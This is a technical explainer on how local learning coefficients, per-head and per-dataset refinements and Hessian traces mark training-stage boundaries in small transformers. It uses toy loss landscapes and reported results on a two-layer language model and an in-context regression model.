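# Whole-model and component-level signals of training-stage boundaries in transformers

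## How training stages are measured for a whole model and for its parts

Training adjusts a language model's weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes, in small steps. The model improves unevenly. Researchers often find that it acquires one ability or internal mechanism during one stretch of training and another during a later stretch, and they call these stretches stages. To find the boundaries between stages, they compute a number for the whole model at many points in training and look for places where its trend changes. They can also compute the same kind of number for a single part of the model, or on a single kind of text, and the resulting boundaries do not always match those of the whole model.

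An attention head, a small unit inside the model, can change its role during training, and a curve for the whole model may not show the change. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) examined the heads of a small language model at step 8,500 and again at the end of training. One head at first helped to complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". By the end, those words were no longer among the predictions that depended on it most, and it was helping to close brackets and quotation marks.

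### Loss, checkpoints and attention heads

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. This is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The next-token loss is the average over positions and over many texts, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. Researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Every curve discussed below has one value per checkpoint, so a change that appears and disappears between two checkpoints doesn't show up in any curve.

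A transformer processes tokens in layers, each with several parallel attention heads. At every position, a head distributes its attention over that position and the ones before it, then carries information from the positions it attends to into the current one. One group of the head's weights determines where it attends, and another determines what information it carries.

The model in the example has two layers of eight attention heads and about three million weights. It has no other processing blocks, which makes it easier to isolate what the heads do. It trained for about 50,000 steps on a subset of the Pile, a large public text collection. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already divided the same run into five stages, LM1 to LM5, in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. The head that moved from "Fitzgerald" to brackets is labeled 0:7, meaning head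 7 of layer 0, with both counts starting at zero.

Wang and colleagues sort the sixteen heads into four types.

- A previous-token head attends mainly to the token just before the current one. At "York" in "New York", it attends to "New". The model has two, 0:1 and 0:4.
- An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it. If the name "Dursley" has appeared once and the tokenizer splits it into "D", "urs" and "ley", then at the second "urs" the head raises the probability of "ley". There are two of these as well, 1:6 and 1:7, and they depend on the previous-token heads, which record at each position which token came before it.
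- A multigram head mainly helps to predict common token sequences, either contiguous ("Associated Press") or with gaps ("prevent ... from"). Bracket-matching counts as a sequence with a gap. Eleven heads are of this type.
- A current-token head attends almost entirely to its own position. The model has one, 0:5, and its function remains partly unexplained.

Attention patterns alone identify some of these types. Hoogland and colleagues feed the model random token sequences and measure how much attention each head gives to the preceding token (the previous-token score) or to an earlier occurrence of the current token (the prefix-matching score). To identify the other types, researchers need to know which predictions depend on a head, so they use ablation, replacing the head's output and measuring how much the loss rises. The replacement may be zero, the head's average output over a dataset,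 or its output on another, randomly chosen input. Wang and colleagues mostly use the average. For each head, they take 100,000 text samples, select the 1,000 predictions whose loss rises most, and check which pattern explains the largest share of them.

The labels describe what each head does at the end of training. "Induction head 1:6" at step 3,000 means the head that will later do induction, though it may be doing something else at that step.

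### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how precisely a model's weights must be set to keep its loss as low as it is. Two checkpoints with the same loss can have different LLCs. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted the measure from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different weight settings give the same output.

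Picture every possible setting of the weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and the loss as a height above that space. Take a point w\* at the bottom of a valley. Around it lies a region of settings whose loss exceeds the loss at w\* by less than some small amount ε. Call the volume of that region V(ε). As ε falls towards zero the volume shrinks too, and in the simplest case it follows a power law:

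V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC. (In general a power of log(1/ε) also multiplies the right-hand side, but λ still governs the rate.)

Lau and colleagues illustrate this with two weights. For the loss w₁² + w₂², which forms a round bowl, the low-loss area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. For w₁²·w₂⁴, which is zero along both axes, the area is proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. When ε shrinks to a hundredth of its value, the low-loss area shrinks to a hundredth for the bowl but only to about a third for the other loss, so many more settings near that minimum still have low enough loss. Mathematicians call such a minimum more degenerate, and a lower LLC means more degeneracy.

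Equivalently, λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when an already small error is halved. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes the LLC as the effective number of weight directions that the data constrain. This is correct up to a factor of two, because each direction in which the loss rises quadratically contributes 1/2. A loss that rises quadratically in all d directions therefore has λ = d/2. If the loss is a sum of terms that each depend on one weight, a weight that does not affect the loss contributes 0, and a weight that enters only through its fourth power contributes 1/4. Steepness does not affect the LLC, so a·w² has the same LLC for every positive a.

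### Estimating it at a checkpoint

Nobody can measure a volume in three million dimensions directly. The estimator of Lau and colleagues instead perturbs the weights at random around the checkpoint, within limits, and records how much worse the model becomes:

λ̂(w\*) = nβ · [ mean loss over the sampled weights − loss at w\* ]

Here n is the number of training samples and β a constant explained below. The samples come from a probability distribution over weights proportional to

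exp( −nβ · loss(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w\*‖² )

so that a setting becomes less likely as its loss rises and as it moves away from the checkpoint.

The case of one weight and no γ term shows most easily why this should return an exponent. If the loss is a·w², the distribution is a bell curve, and the mean excess loss under it is 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, whatever the value of a. A larger a makes the loss rise faster away from the minimum but also keeps the samples closer to it, and the two effects cancel exactly. For w⁴ the same calculation gives 1/4, and both values match the exponents from the volume law.

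To draw the samples, researchers use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD. It resembles ordinary training with noise added. Starting from the checkpoint, each step changes the weights by

(η/2) · [ −nβ · (gradient of the loss on a small batch) + γ · (w\* − w) ] + random noise of variance η

where η is the step size. The gradient pulls towards lower loss, the γ term pulls back towards the checkpoint, and the noise keeps the weights moving, so that they wander over the surrounding region instead of settling at one point. The estimate uses the average loss along the way.

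A larger inverse temperature β confines the samples to regions of lower loss. The theoretically recommended value is 1/log n, where n is the dataset size. Because β always appears multiplied by n, the product nβ acts like an effective amount of data. For a large dataset, the recommended value makes the gradient term so strong that the step size has to be tiny. Hoogland and colleagues therefore replace n with the batch size m and set nβ to m/log m, which is 21.7 for batches of 100.

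The localization strength γ sets how strongly the sampler is pulled back toward w\*. Lau and colleagues introduced it as a soft substitute for a hard boundary around the checkpoint, since keeping a sampler inside a small ball is awkward. The pull also matters because the LLC is strictly defined only at a minimum, and a checkpoint in mid-training is seldom at one, so without it the samples could drift to weights with lower loss. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training once γ was large enough, but *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) treats the term as ad hoc away from a minimum. Wang and colleagues trust the order of their estimates more than the values. The order is enough for comparing heads, though an estimate can also fail outright when the settings are wrong.

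For the two-layer model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 independent chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint. They used the same random seed at every checkpoint, so the batches and noise were also the same. This smoothed the curve without changing its shape, which matters because the next step is to take its slope.

### Reading a boundary off the curve

This method defines a stage boundary as a plateau of the LLC curve. The idea comes from Bayesian learning, in which probability concentrates in the region of weight space with the lowest free energy. Free energy is approximately n · loss + λ · log n, where n is the amount of data and λ is the region's LLC. Suppose region A has the higher loss and region B the higher LLC. With little data, A can have the lower free energy because it is simpler. As n grows, the loss term outweighs the logarithmic term, and B has the lower free energy once n ·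 (loss of A − loss of B) exceeds (λ of B − λ of A) · log n. The probability then moves quickly from A to B and the LLC jumps, with a plateau before and after.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, points out that the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning. Ordinary training is not Bayesian, and Hoogland and colleagues use the theory as an analogy. They expect the changes in a larger model to be more gradual, with only brief pauses between them, and they look for these pauses.

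They first smooth the LLC curve lightly with a Gaussian process, a statistical method for fitting a curve through noisy points. Then they take the slope of the smoothed curve against the logarithm of the training step, because the LLC, like the loss, changes more slowly as training goes on. They place a boundary where this slope is zero, which is unambiguous at a peak or a trough. A curve can also rise, pause and rise again without becoming quite flat. They count such a pause as a boundary if the absolute value of the slope reaches a local minimum there and that minimum is below a set tolerance.

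The result depends on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance, and whether the scale uses the step or its logarithm. Once these are fixed, the procedure needs no further judgement. The choice of scale doesn't affect a true peak, where the slope is zero either way, but it can determine whether a shoulder counts. It also changes the width of an event. On a logarithmic axis, steps 8,000 to 9,000 take up about a sixth of the width of steps 1,000 to 2,000, so smoothing can easily remove a brief change late in training.

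Most experience with this procedure comes from small models, and *Math for AI safety* calls the validation so far preliminary. However, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* lists uses of the LLC and related methods on openly released Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and on a 9-billion-weight reward model, which scores other models' answers. Estimating the LLC of a large model takes less work than tracking it through training and finding its plateaus.

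### Restricting the measurement to one head or one kind of data

The LLC depends on which weights are allowed to vary and on the data used to compute the loss. Wang and colleagues change each in turn and call the results refined LLCs.

The weight-refined LLC of a head is defined by splitting the checkpoint's weights into v\*, the weights of that head, and u\*, all the others, and keeping the others frozen at u\*. The loss then depends only on the head's weights, which form a space with far fewer dimensions, and the definition by shrinking volume applies there as before. The estimator still uses SGLD, which computes its step as usual but applies it only to the head's weights.

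For example, a two-weight model with loss w₁² + w₂⁴ has an LLC of 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 at the origin. The LLC restricted to w₁, with w₂ frozen, is 1/2, and the LLC restricted to w₂, with w₁ frozen, is 1/4. These add up to the full LLC because the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each weight. Transformer heads use one another's output, so their refined LLCs do not generally add up to the model's LLC. For the same reason, a head's curve can move while its own weights stay fixed, if changes elsewhere make the precise values of those weights matter more or less. A plateau in one head's curve shows when a change occurred in how much the model's loss depends on that head. Finding out what the head was doing before and after requires a further test, such as ablation.

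The data-refined LLC lets all weights vary and replaces the training text with data from another distribution, such as computer code. Both the SGLD steps and the average loss use this data, but the model is not trained on it.

Combining the two restrictions gives a number for one head on one kind of data:

λ̂(w\*; head, data) = nβ · [ mean loss on the chosen data, with only the head's weights sampled − loss on the chosen data at w\* ]

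Wang and colleagues interpret a head's value on a dataset as the amount of information its weights hold about the patterns in that data. Code constantly repeats variable names and syntax, so an induction head should have a higher value on code than on general text, and a head that stores phrases from news reports should have a lower one.

### Curvature and the Hessian trace

An older method describes the loss around a checkpoint by its curvature. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, with one row and one column for each weight. Its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, adds up the loss's curvature along each weight.

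For three million weights the table has nine trillion entries, but estimating the trace doesn't require computing them all. The method draws many random vectors v, whose entries are +1 or −1, and averages vᵀHv over them to estimate the trace of H. Standard software computes the product Hv without writing out the table. Wang and colleagues used 50 random vectors and 100 data samples for each estimate, and found that changing either number had little effect, except that smaller numbers gave noisier estimates. Estimating the LLC requires more careful tuning.

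Restricting the trace to one head again means treating the loss as a function of that head's weights only, so the trace sums only the diagonal entries for those weights. The whole-model trace is therefore always exactly the sum of the traces of its parts, which is not always true of LLCs. A change in one head's trace always enters the total, but it may be tiny compared with the rest, or a change in another part may cancel it. Changing the data works as it does for the LLC.

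The Hessian trace and the local learning coefficient (LLC) measure different properties of the loss near a minimum. If the loss is a·w², the trace is 2a and the LLC is 1/2, so making the valley steeper changes the trace but not the LLC. If the loss is w⁴, the trace at the minimum is zero, as it is for a weight that has no effect on the loss, but the LLC is 1/4 for w⁴ and 0 for the weight with no effect. The two are also calculated differently. The trace uses second derivatives at a single point, while the LLC estimate uses first derivatives at many nearby points. If both show a boundary at the same step, a shared error of method is therefore a less likely explanation.

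### Where a local boundary can appear

With these tools the question about step 8,000 becomes more definite. Suppose the curve for one head, or for one kind of data, has a boundary at some step. Then there are four possible outcomes for the whole model on its ordinary training distribution:

- the boundary appears in the whole-model loss, as a flat stretch or a bend in its fall;
- it appears in the whole-model LLC, as a plateau;
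- it appears in the whole-model curvature, as a turn in the Hessian trace;
- it appears in none of them.

More than one of the first three can hold at once. A change may be clear in the LLC and the trace but barely visible in the loss. "Appears" also needs a margin in time, because smoothing can shift a plateau by a few checkpoints. However, a wide enough margin will match almost any local boundary with some global one. A match in time does not prove a common cause, since several heads may be changing at once.

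Hoogland and colleagues expected only "macroscopic" changes to appear as separate stages in the whole-model local learning coefficient (LLC). One such change is the emergence of in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text better. If one of sixteen attention heads switches from word endings to brackets, that change may or may not be large enough to appear as a separate stage.

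## Why a part of a model can change while the whole appears not to

An attention head can switch from word endings to brackets without the change appearing in any whole-model curve, for four reasons. The switch may affect too few predictions, or it may happen among so many other changes that their sum looks smooth. A change elsewhere in the model may cancel its effect. Or two heads may do overlapping work, so that the loss depends on their combined effect and hardly at all on how they divide the work. Simple arithmetic and loss functions of only a few weights are enough to show how strong each effect can be and which whole-model signals it affects.

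### Changes that affect few predictions

Suppose a head learns to close brackets, and the loss falls by 0.5 nats on the 1 percent of tokens where this helps. (A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms. A fall of 0.5 nats makes the right token about 1.65 times as probable.) The mean loss then falls by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 nats. Hoogland and colleagues measured a fall of 0.18 nats over the 2,000 steps of stage LM3 in the two-layer model, which is already about 0.005 nats every 55 steps. If the head takes 500 steps to learn this, the mean loss falls about 11 percent faster during those steps, and then the decline returns to its former rate.

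Measurement noise makes a change in a few tokens harder to detect in the average loss. Suppose that between two checkpoints the loss falls by 0.5 nats on 1,000 of 100,000 tokens, which lowers the mean by 0.005 nats. If the loss on each token also changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the mean change over all the tokens has a standard error of 0.0016 nats, so the fall is about three standard errors. Over the 1,000 affected tokens alone, the standard error rises to 0.016 nats, but the fall is 0.5 nats, or more than thirty standard errors. In general, if a change affects a share p of the tokens, measuring only those tokens improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 1/√p, but this requires knowing which tokens they are.

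The Hessian trace shrinks with the share in the same way as the loss, but the LLC does not. Take a weight w that matters equally on every token and adds 100·w² to the mean loss. If it mattered on only 1 percent of the tokens, it would add w². Its contribution to the trace is 200 in the one case and 2 in the other. Its LLC is 1/2 in both, so in theory a rare pattern counts as much as a common one. In practice the sampler's pull towards the checkpoint, with strength γ, weakens this advantage. For a loss of a·w², the estimate with the pull included is

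λ̂ = ½ · 2nβa / (2nβa + γ)

Setting nβ = 21.7 and, for illustration, γ = 100 gives 0.49 for a = 100 and 0.15 for a = 1. The estimated LLC therefore also understates rare patterns, though much less than the trace does.

### Many changes close together

A fall in loss can be abrupt on some of the data and still leave no mark on the mean, because other falls come just before and just after it. An S-shaped curve describes one such drop:

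remaining loss at step t = A / (1 + exp((t − t₀)/s))

Here A is the size of the drop, t₀ its midpoint and s its width. With s = 100 steps, the drop goes from 10% to 90% complete in about 440 steps. Twenty of these drops, each of 0.05 nats and starting at equal intervals, lower the total by 1 nat. The interval determines whether the total looks like a staircase or a ramp. The table gives values for the middle of the series.

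| Steps between drops | Slowest fall (average = 1) | Fastest fall (average = 1) | Largest departure from a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 2.50 | 0.009 nats |
| 400 | 0.86 | 1.14 | 0.001 nats |
| 200 | 0.998 | 1.002 | 0.00002 nats |

With 1,000 steps between drops, the total loss almost stops falling after each one, so a search for plateaus would find them. With 400 steps, its rate of decline varies by only 14 percent in either direction, and with 200, it falls in a practically straight line. The individual drops are equally abrupt in all three cases. Researchers call an abrupt improvement that the total loss obscures a hidden breakthrough, and they have looked for examples in language models by splitting up the loss.

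Equal spacing makes the total smoother than it would usually be. If the drops come at random times, on average one every Δ steps, the rate of fall varies around its mean with a relative standard deviation of √(Δ/6s). At one drop per 200 steps this is 58 percent, and the curve is visibly uneven. Reducing it to 10 percent requires one drop every 6 steps, or about 670 drops of 0.0015 nats each over the same 4,000 steps. A model that learns thousands of separate patterns from text could produce that many drops, but sixteen heads that each change their role once or twice would produce too few.

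With only a few dozen changes, the total loss curve should still be somewhat uneven. But a slow stretch in the curve marks a gap between clusters of drops, and several heads can change within one cluster without any boundary between them. The argument also holds only if the drops are similar in size, since a single drop of 0.5 nats would stand out among any number of small ones.

### Opposite changes, and when coefficients add

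Training can reduce the mean loss while the loss on some tokens rises. If the loss falls by 0.2 nats on 10 percent of the tokens and rises by 0.1 nats on another 20 percent, the mean does not change. The LLCs of heads can also move in opposite directions, as Wang and colleagues observed between the two layers during LM3. Whether these changes cancel in the whole-model LLC depends on whether the LLCs of the parts add up to the LLC of the whole.

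The earlier two-weight example, w₁² + w₂⁴, is a case of a general rule: they add up whenever the loss splits into K₁(u) + K₂(v), where u stands for the weights of one part and v for those of the other. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, proved this with an integral that is closely related to the volume of low-loss weights:

Z(N) = ∫ exp(−N · K(w)) dw

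As N grows, only weights with a loss below roughly 1/N still contribute much, so Z(N) shrinks like N^(−λ), again apart from a power of a logarithm. When the loss is a sum of K₁(u) and K₂(v), the exponential splits into one factor for each part, and so does the integral. The integral's two factors shrink like N^(−λ₁) and N^(−λ₂), so their product shrinks like N^(−(λ₁+λ₂)). The exponents λ₁ and λ₂ are also the weight-refined LLCs of the parts, because freezing v at its minimum leaves only K₁, and freezing u at its minimum leaves only K₂.

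Two heads would meet this condition if one affected only the predictions at certain tokens and the other affected only the predictions at the rest. The mean loss would then be a sum over two separate sets of tokens. Heads that contribute to the same predictions generally do not meet the condition.

Suppose the condition holds and the loss near the model's weights at some checkpoint is u² + v⁴, with u and v measured from the minimum. At a later checkpoint, the model has reached another minimum, where the loss is u⁴ + v². The LLC of one part, u, has fallen from 1/2 to 1/4, and that of the other, v, has risen from 1/4 to 1/2, so the whole-model LLC is 3/4 at both checkpoints. The other whole-model signals do not change either. The Hessian trace is 2 at both checkpoints, since only the quadratic term contributes to it, and the loss at the minimum is 0 at both.

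The two landscapes are identical except that u and v are swapped, so any quantity that treats all weights alike must have the same value in both. Better measurement of the whole model would therefore not help. Only a checkpoint saved while the model is moving from one minimum to the other could show a difference.

### Parts that do overlapping work

Suppose two heads add contributions u and v to the same prediction, and the loss is (u + v)². With v frozen at 0 the loss is u², and with u frozen at 0 it is v², so each head has an LLC of 1/2. The LLC of the two together is also 1/2, even though their separate LLCs add up to 1.

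If we replace u and v with p = u + v and q = u − v, the loss becomes p² and does not depend on q. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives the general rule. A suitable change of variables turns the loss into a product of powers, u₁^k₁ · u₂^k₂ and so on. If the change also stretches volumes by a factor proportional to u₁^h₁ · u₂^h₂ and so on, the LLC is the smallest of the values (hᵢ + 1)/kᵢ. Here the stretching is constant, so h = 0, and k = 2 for p, which gives an LLC of 1/2. If eight heads share one job in this way, their separate LLCs add up to 4, but the LLC of the whole is still 1/2. The other heads can make up for a change in one head when they are free to vary, but not when they are frozen.

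The trace of the Hessian is exactly the sum of the traces of its diagonal blocks, even when the parts of the model interact. For (u + v)², u and v each contribute 2, so the trace is 4. The two off-diagonal entries, which measure the interaction between u and v, also equal 2, but the trace does not include them.

When two heads overlap, one can take over all of the other's work without changing the loss, the LLC or the Hessian trace. Let the loss be (u + v − 1)², so that the two heads together must supply a total of 1, and let the model move in a straight line from u = 1, v = 0 to u = 0, v = 1. Throughout the move, the loss stays at 0 and the whole model keeps an LLC of 1/2 and a Hessian trace of 4. The curves for the separate heads don't show the transfer either, since each head keeps an LLC of 1/2 and a trace of 2. Ablation does show it, because setting u to zero raises the loss from 0 to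 1 at the start of the move and changes nothing at the end.

One part may also work only through another, as when a later head uses an earlier head's output. If the effect is proportional to the product of two weights, and its best value is zero, the loss is u²v². If u grows from 0 to 1 while v stays at 0, the loss stays at 0. At the starting point both weights have k = 2 and h = 0, so the LLC is 1/2. Near the end point the loss is close to v², and the LLC is again 1/2. The LLC of v alone, however, rises from 0 to 1/2, because v has no effect on the loss while u is zero. The trace of the Hessian is 2u² + 2v², which rises from 0 to 2, so the curvature of the whole model changes even though its loss and LLC do not. Although u is the weight that moved, its own LLC is 0 at both ends, and the boundary appears in the LLC curve for v.

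| Loss | Point (u, v) | LLC of u | LLC of v | LLC of the whole | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v⁴ | (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2 |
| u⁴ + v² | (0, 0) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 2 |
| (u + v)² | (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 |
| u²v² | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| u²v² | (1, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |

The sum of the parts can thus be equal to, larger than or smaller than the whole. This comparison uses exact values, which estimates may not match. At the starting point of u²v², two weights tie for the smallest value of (h + 1)/k, and by Lin's formula a tie introduces a logarithmic factor. If the sampler covers the square from −1 to 1 in both weights, with no pull towards the checkpoint, the estimate there is about 1/2 − 1/(log(nβ) + 1.96). For nβ = 21.7, this gives 0.30, while the estimate near (1, 0) is close to 1/2. A measured LLC curve could therefore rise in this example even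 though the exact LLC is the same at both ends.

A part of a model can have a higher LLC than the whole, even though it has fewer weights. This cannot happen when the loss splits into separate terms, because each term adds a positive amount or zero to the LLC. For complex variables, a property called inversion of adjunction guarantees that freezing some of the variables never raises the quantity that underlies the LLC. Jaudon (2026), in *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs*, notes that this property fails for real variables.

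Jaudon computes a value of 3/2 for the function x² + y² + z², which leads to an example with real weights. Suppose the loss is (u − x² − y² − z²)². If u is frozen at 0, the loss is the square of Jaudon's function. Squaring halves the value, so the part made up of x, y and z has an LLC of 3/4. If u also varies, we can replace it with p = u − x² − y² − z². The loss is then p², and the whole has an LLC of 1/2. With d weights instead of three, the part has an LLC of d/4, while the whole still has 1/2. The whole-model LLC therefore doesn't limit how large a head's LLC can be or how much it can change.

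These landscapes show that the definitions allow a part of a model to change while the whole appears not to. None of them models a real attention head, which has thousands of weights, and only measurements on trained transformers can show how often this happens in practice.

### Heads that specialize one after another

A simplified attention layer is closer to a language model than these landscapes are, and its training can still be followed with equations. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) used such a layer in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* to study how several heads divide a task. They started from the observation that heads in real transformers take on new roles in distinct stages, while many other heads remain redundant.

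In the single-location model, the input is a sequence of vectors, each with D entries. Every vector contains noise, and one, at a random position, also contains a signal. The task is to output the vector with the signal. The signal is a mixture of a few hidden directions that are the same for every sequence, in random proportions that differ between sequences. The network has only one layer, an attention layer. Each head is one vector that scores every position by how well the input there lines up with it. Softmax turns the scores into attention, and the output is the average of what the heads retrieve. In the main analysis, there are no learned weights after the attention step.

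The network trains by gradient descent on fresh data with a squared-error loss. Sagitova and colleagues let D grow without limit while the number of heads, the number of hidden directions and the sequence length stay fixed. Training then reduces to a small set of equations for how closely each head aligns with each hidden direction and with the other heads.

If the signal has a nonzero average, all heads first turn quickly towards that average and do not yet differ in what they do. Identical heads receive identical gradients, so only small random differences from initialization and data sampling can drive them apart. These differences start at order 1/√D and grow exponentially, so the time before the heads separate is proportional to the logarithm of D. In a simulation with D = 10,000 and two heads, the shared movement took about 1 unit of training time and the separation began at about 10.

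The heads then separate along the direction in which the signal varies most between sequences, followed by the other directions in order of decreasing variance. At first the growth rate is proportional to the variance, so a direction with variance 8 grows four times as fast as one with variance 2. Between these steps, training slows near saddle points, where the gradient is almost zero but the loss could still fall in some directions. A mathematical result covers the beginning of this process, assuming that the average signal and the initial weights are small. For the later steps, Sagitova and colleagues rely on a heuristic argument and numerical solutions of the equations.

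With the standard softmax, each head learns a mixture of the directions. At each step in this sequence, many heads separate along a new direction at once, rather than one head emerging. In a run with three directions and eight heads, the heads moved towards the eight possible combinations of plus and minus signs, with one sign per direction.

Sagitova and colleagues date specialization by the distance between the heads, and they do not claim that the total loss marks every step. In the limit they study, the weights follow the gradient exactly, so the loss never rises. It is nearly constant near a saddle point and falls when the heads move away. Their equations therefore suggest that a direction with a large variance, well separated from the next, should produce a plateau followed by a drop. Even then, the loss changes noticeably later than the heads, because near the saddle its fall depends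 on the square of their alignment with the new direction. When the alignment has reached a tenth of some small value, the loss has fallen by only a hundredth of the amount it will have fallen at that value.

If two directions have the same variance, the heads learn them at the same time, and the loss drops once for both. If the variances are close, the two drops can merge like the closely spaced ones in the table of staggered drops. Learning a direction with a small variance lowers the loss only a little. The total loss can therefore have fewer visible drops than there are directions to learn.

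A single head can also change without a new step. The loss stays the same if two heads exchange roles, for the same reason as in the trade between u and v above. With eight heads, chance differences at the start may leave too many on one side of a direction, and some later cross to the other side. Sagitova and colleagues call such a crossing an excursion. An excursion makes the split more even and lowers the loss, but the head that crosses supplies only an eighth of the output.

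Other heads are close to dispensable. Sagitova and colleagues could remove heads after training, leaving about one per hidden direction, without much harm. With four directions, that meant keeping roughly four of the eight heads. A change in one of the dispensable heads may be obvious in that head's own alignment but have little effect on the total loss.

The steps also followed an order when the vector to be found was an image of a handwritten digit rather than an artificial signal of this kind. The heads specialized for each digit at a characteristic time, which varied little between runs once the initial weights were small. Sagitova and colleagues compare the sequence to the two-layer language model's progress from pairs of tokens to longer sequences and induction. The comparison is loose, because the variances in the data determine the order in the single-location model, whereas an induction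 head also needs the previous-token heads to form first.

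## What whole-model loss, learning coefficient and curvature record

Researchers have tracked the loss, LLC and curvature of two small transformers through training and examined what changed inside each. One is the two-layer language model, and the other learns to infer a linear relationship from examples in its input. There is no curvature measurement for a third model, which sorts lists of numbers, but two of its attention heads visibly divide their work.

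### The language model's five stages

Hoogland and colleagues saved a checkpoint of the language model every 10 steps and computed most of their curves from every tenth checkpoint. Plateaus in the local learning coefficient (LLC) divide the training run as follows.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss (nats) | Change in LLC | Main development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | common token pairs |
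| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | longer common sequences |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | undetermined |

The boundaries around LM3 are barely visible in the loss. On average, it falls by 0.43 nats for each doubling of the step count in LM2, by 0.47 in LM3 and by 0.40 in LM4. Over the same stages, the LLC changes by +7.9, −4.1 and +8.6 per doubling. From the average loss rates alone, training would look like one steady decline from step 900 to step 17,000, followed by a slower one of 0.22 nats per doubling in LM5.

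The last column of the table is based on measurements that don't use the LLC. For LM1, Hoogland and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the frequencies of token pairs in the training text, and the match was closest at about step 900. For LM2, they set the positional embedding to zero, which removes the model's information about each token's position in the text. Before step 900 this barely changed the loss, but afterwards it raised the loss. The model's predictions of the last token in common three- and four-token sequences also improved sharply during LM2.

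The induction circuit, made up of the previous-token heads and the induction heads, took much longer to form than any one stage lasted. A composition score, computed from the weights alone, measures how strongly a later head reads from the directions an earlier head writes to. The future induction heads began to compose with first-layer heads near the start of LM2, before their attention patterns or outputs showed any sign of induction. Attention to the previous token rose slightly in some first-layer heads during LM2, then climbed through LM3 and LM4 in the two that became previous-token heads. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which uses the same stages, places the start of the previous-token heads in LM3 and the start of the induction heads in LM4.

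The evidence for LM4 is the most direct. During this stage, the prefix-matching score rose for the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, while the model's in-context learning score fell. The in-context learning score is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, so a lower score means the model gains more from the earlier text. The change in two of the sixteen heads coincided with this change in behavior and a rise of 8.62 in the whole-model LLC.

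LM3 is harder to interpret. The LLC starts to fall at step 6,500, but the previous-token scores rise gradually across the boundaries on either side of the stage. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interaction between heads may explain the lower LLC, but they do not establish the mechanism. The LLC also falls by only 1.57. It would fall by 1.5 if just three weights that each had a quadratic effect on the loss stopped affecting it entirely.

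Repeated runs make it less likely that the dip is an accident. Hoogland and colleagues trained the model from five seeds, varying its initial weights and data order, and found LM1 to LM4 in every run. LM5 was less consistent, splitting into two further stages in three of the runs. The main run may also contain such a split, but the LLC estimates are noisy late in training, and Hoogland and colleagues drew no conclusion from it.

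They also trained a one-layer version, which cannot form the induction circuit because the circuit needs heads in two successive layers. It learned token pairs, began to use positions and started to improve on longer sequences at step 900, the same step as the two-layer model. But its LLC also had an earlier boundary, at about step 400, and fell between that step and step 900. No one has explained this fall. In both models, a noticeable bump in the loss follows the fall in the LLC, so the loss also changes, but later and less distinctly.

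### A model whose learning coefficient falls by a third

The loss and the LLC differ more sharply in the second transformer, which Hoogland and colleagues trained on in-context linear regression. Each input sequence has eight examples, each made of a vector x with four entries and a number y. The number y is the dot product of x and a hidden vector t, plus some noise, with a new t drawn for each sequence. The model has to predict each y from its x and the earlier examples, and the loss is the squared error.

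The model has two layers, each with four attention heads, and 51,717 weights in total. Unlike the language model, it has feed-forward blocks between its attention layers. It trained for 500,000 steps, always on new sequences, and its LLC curve again divided training into five stages.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss (squared error) | Change in LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 |
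| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 |

During LR1 the model learned to ignore the examples and predict values near zero, which is the best guess when t is unknown and averages zero. During LR2 it learned to use the examples. The ends of both stages are clearly visible in the loss. By step 40,000, 94 percent of the total drop in loss had occurred.

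In LR3 and LR4 together, the LLC lost 56.4 of the 170.4 it had gained, while the loss fell by only 0.12, less than 5 percent of its total fall. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the LLC's fall. When Hoogland and colleagues repeated the LLC estimate with different random seeds, the standard deviation averaged 4.2 over training. The LLC fell by about three times that amount in LR3 and more than ten times in LR4. All five training runs also showed the same five stages, with little variation between runs.

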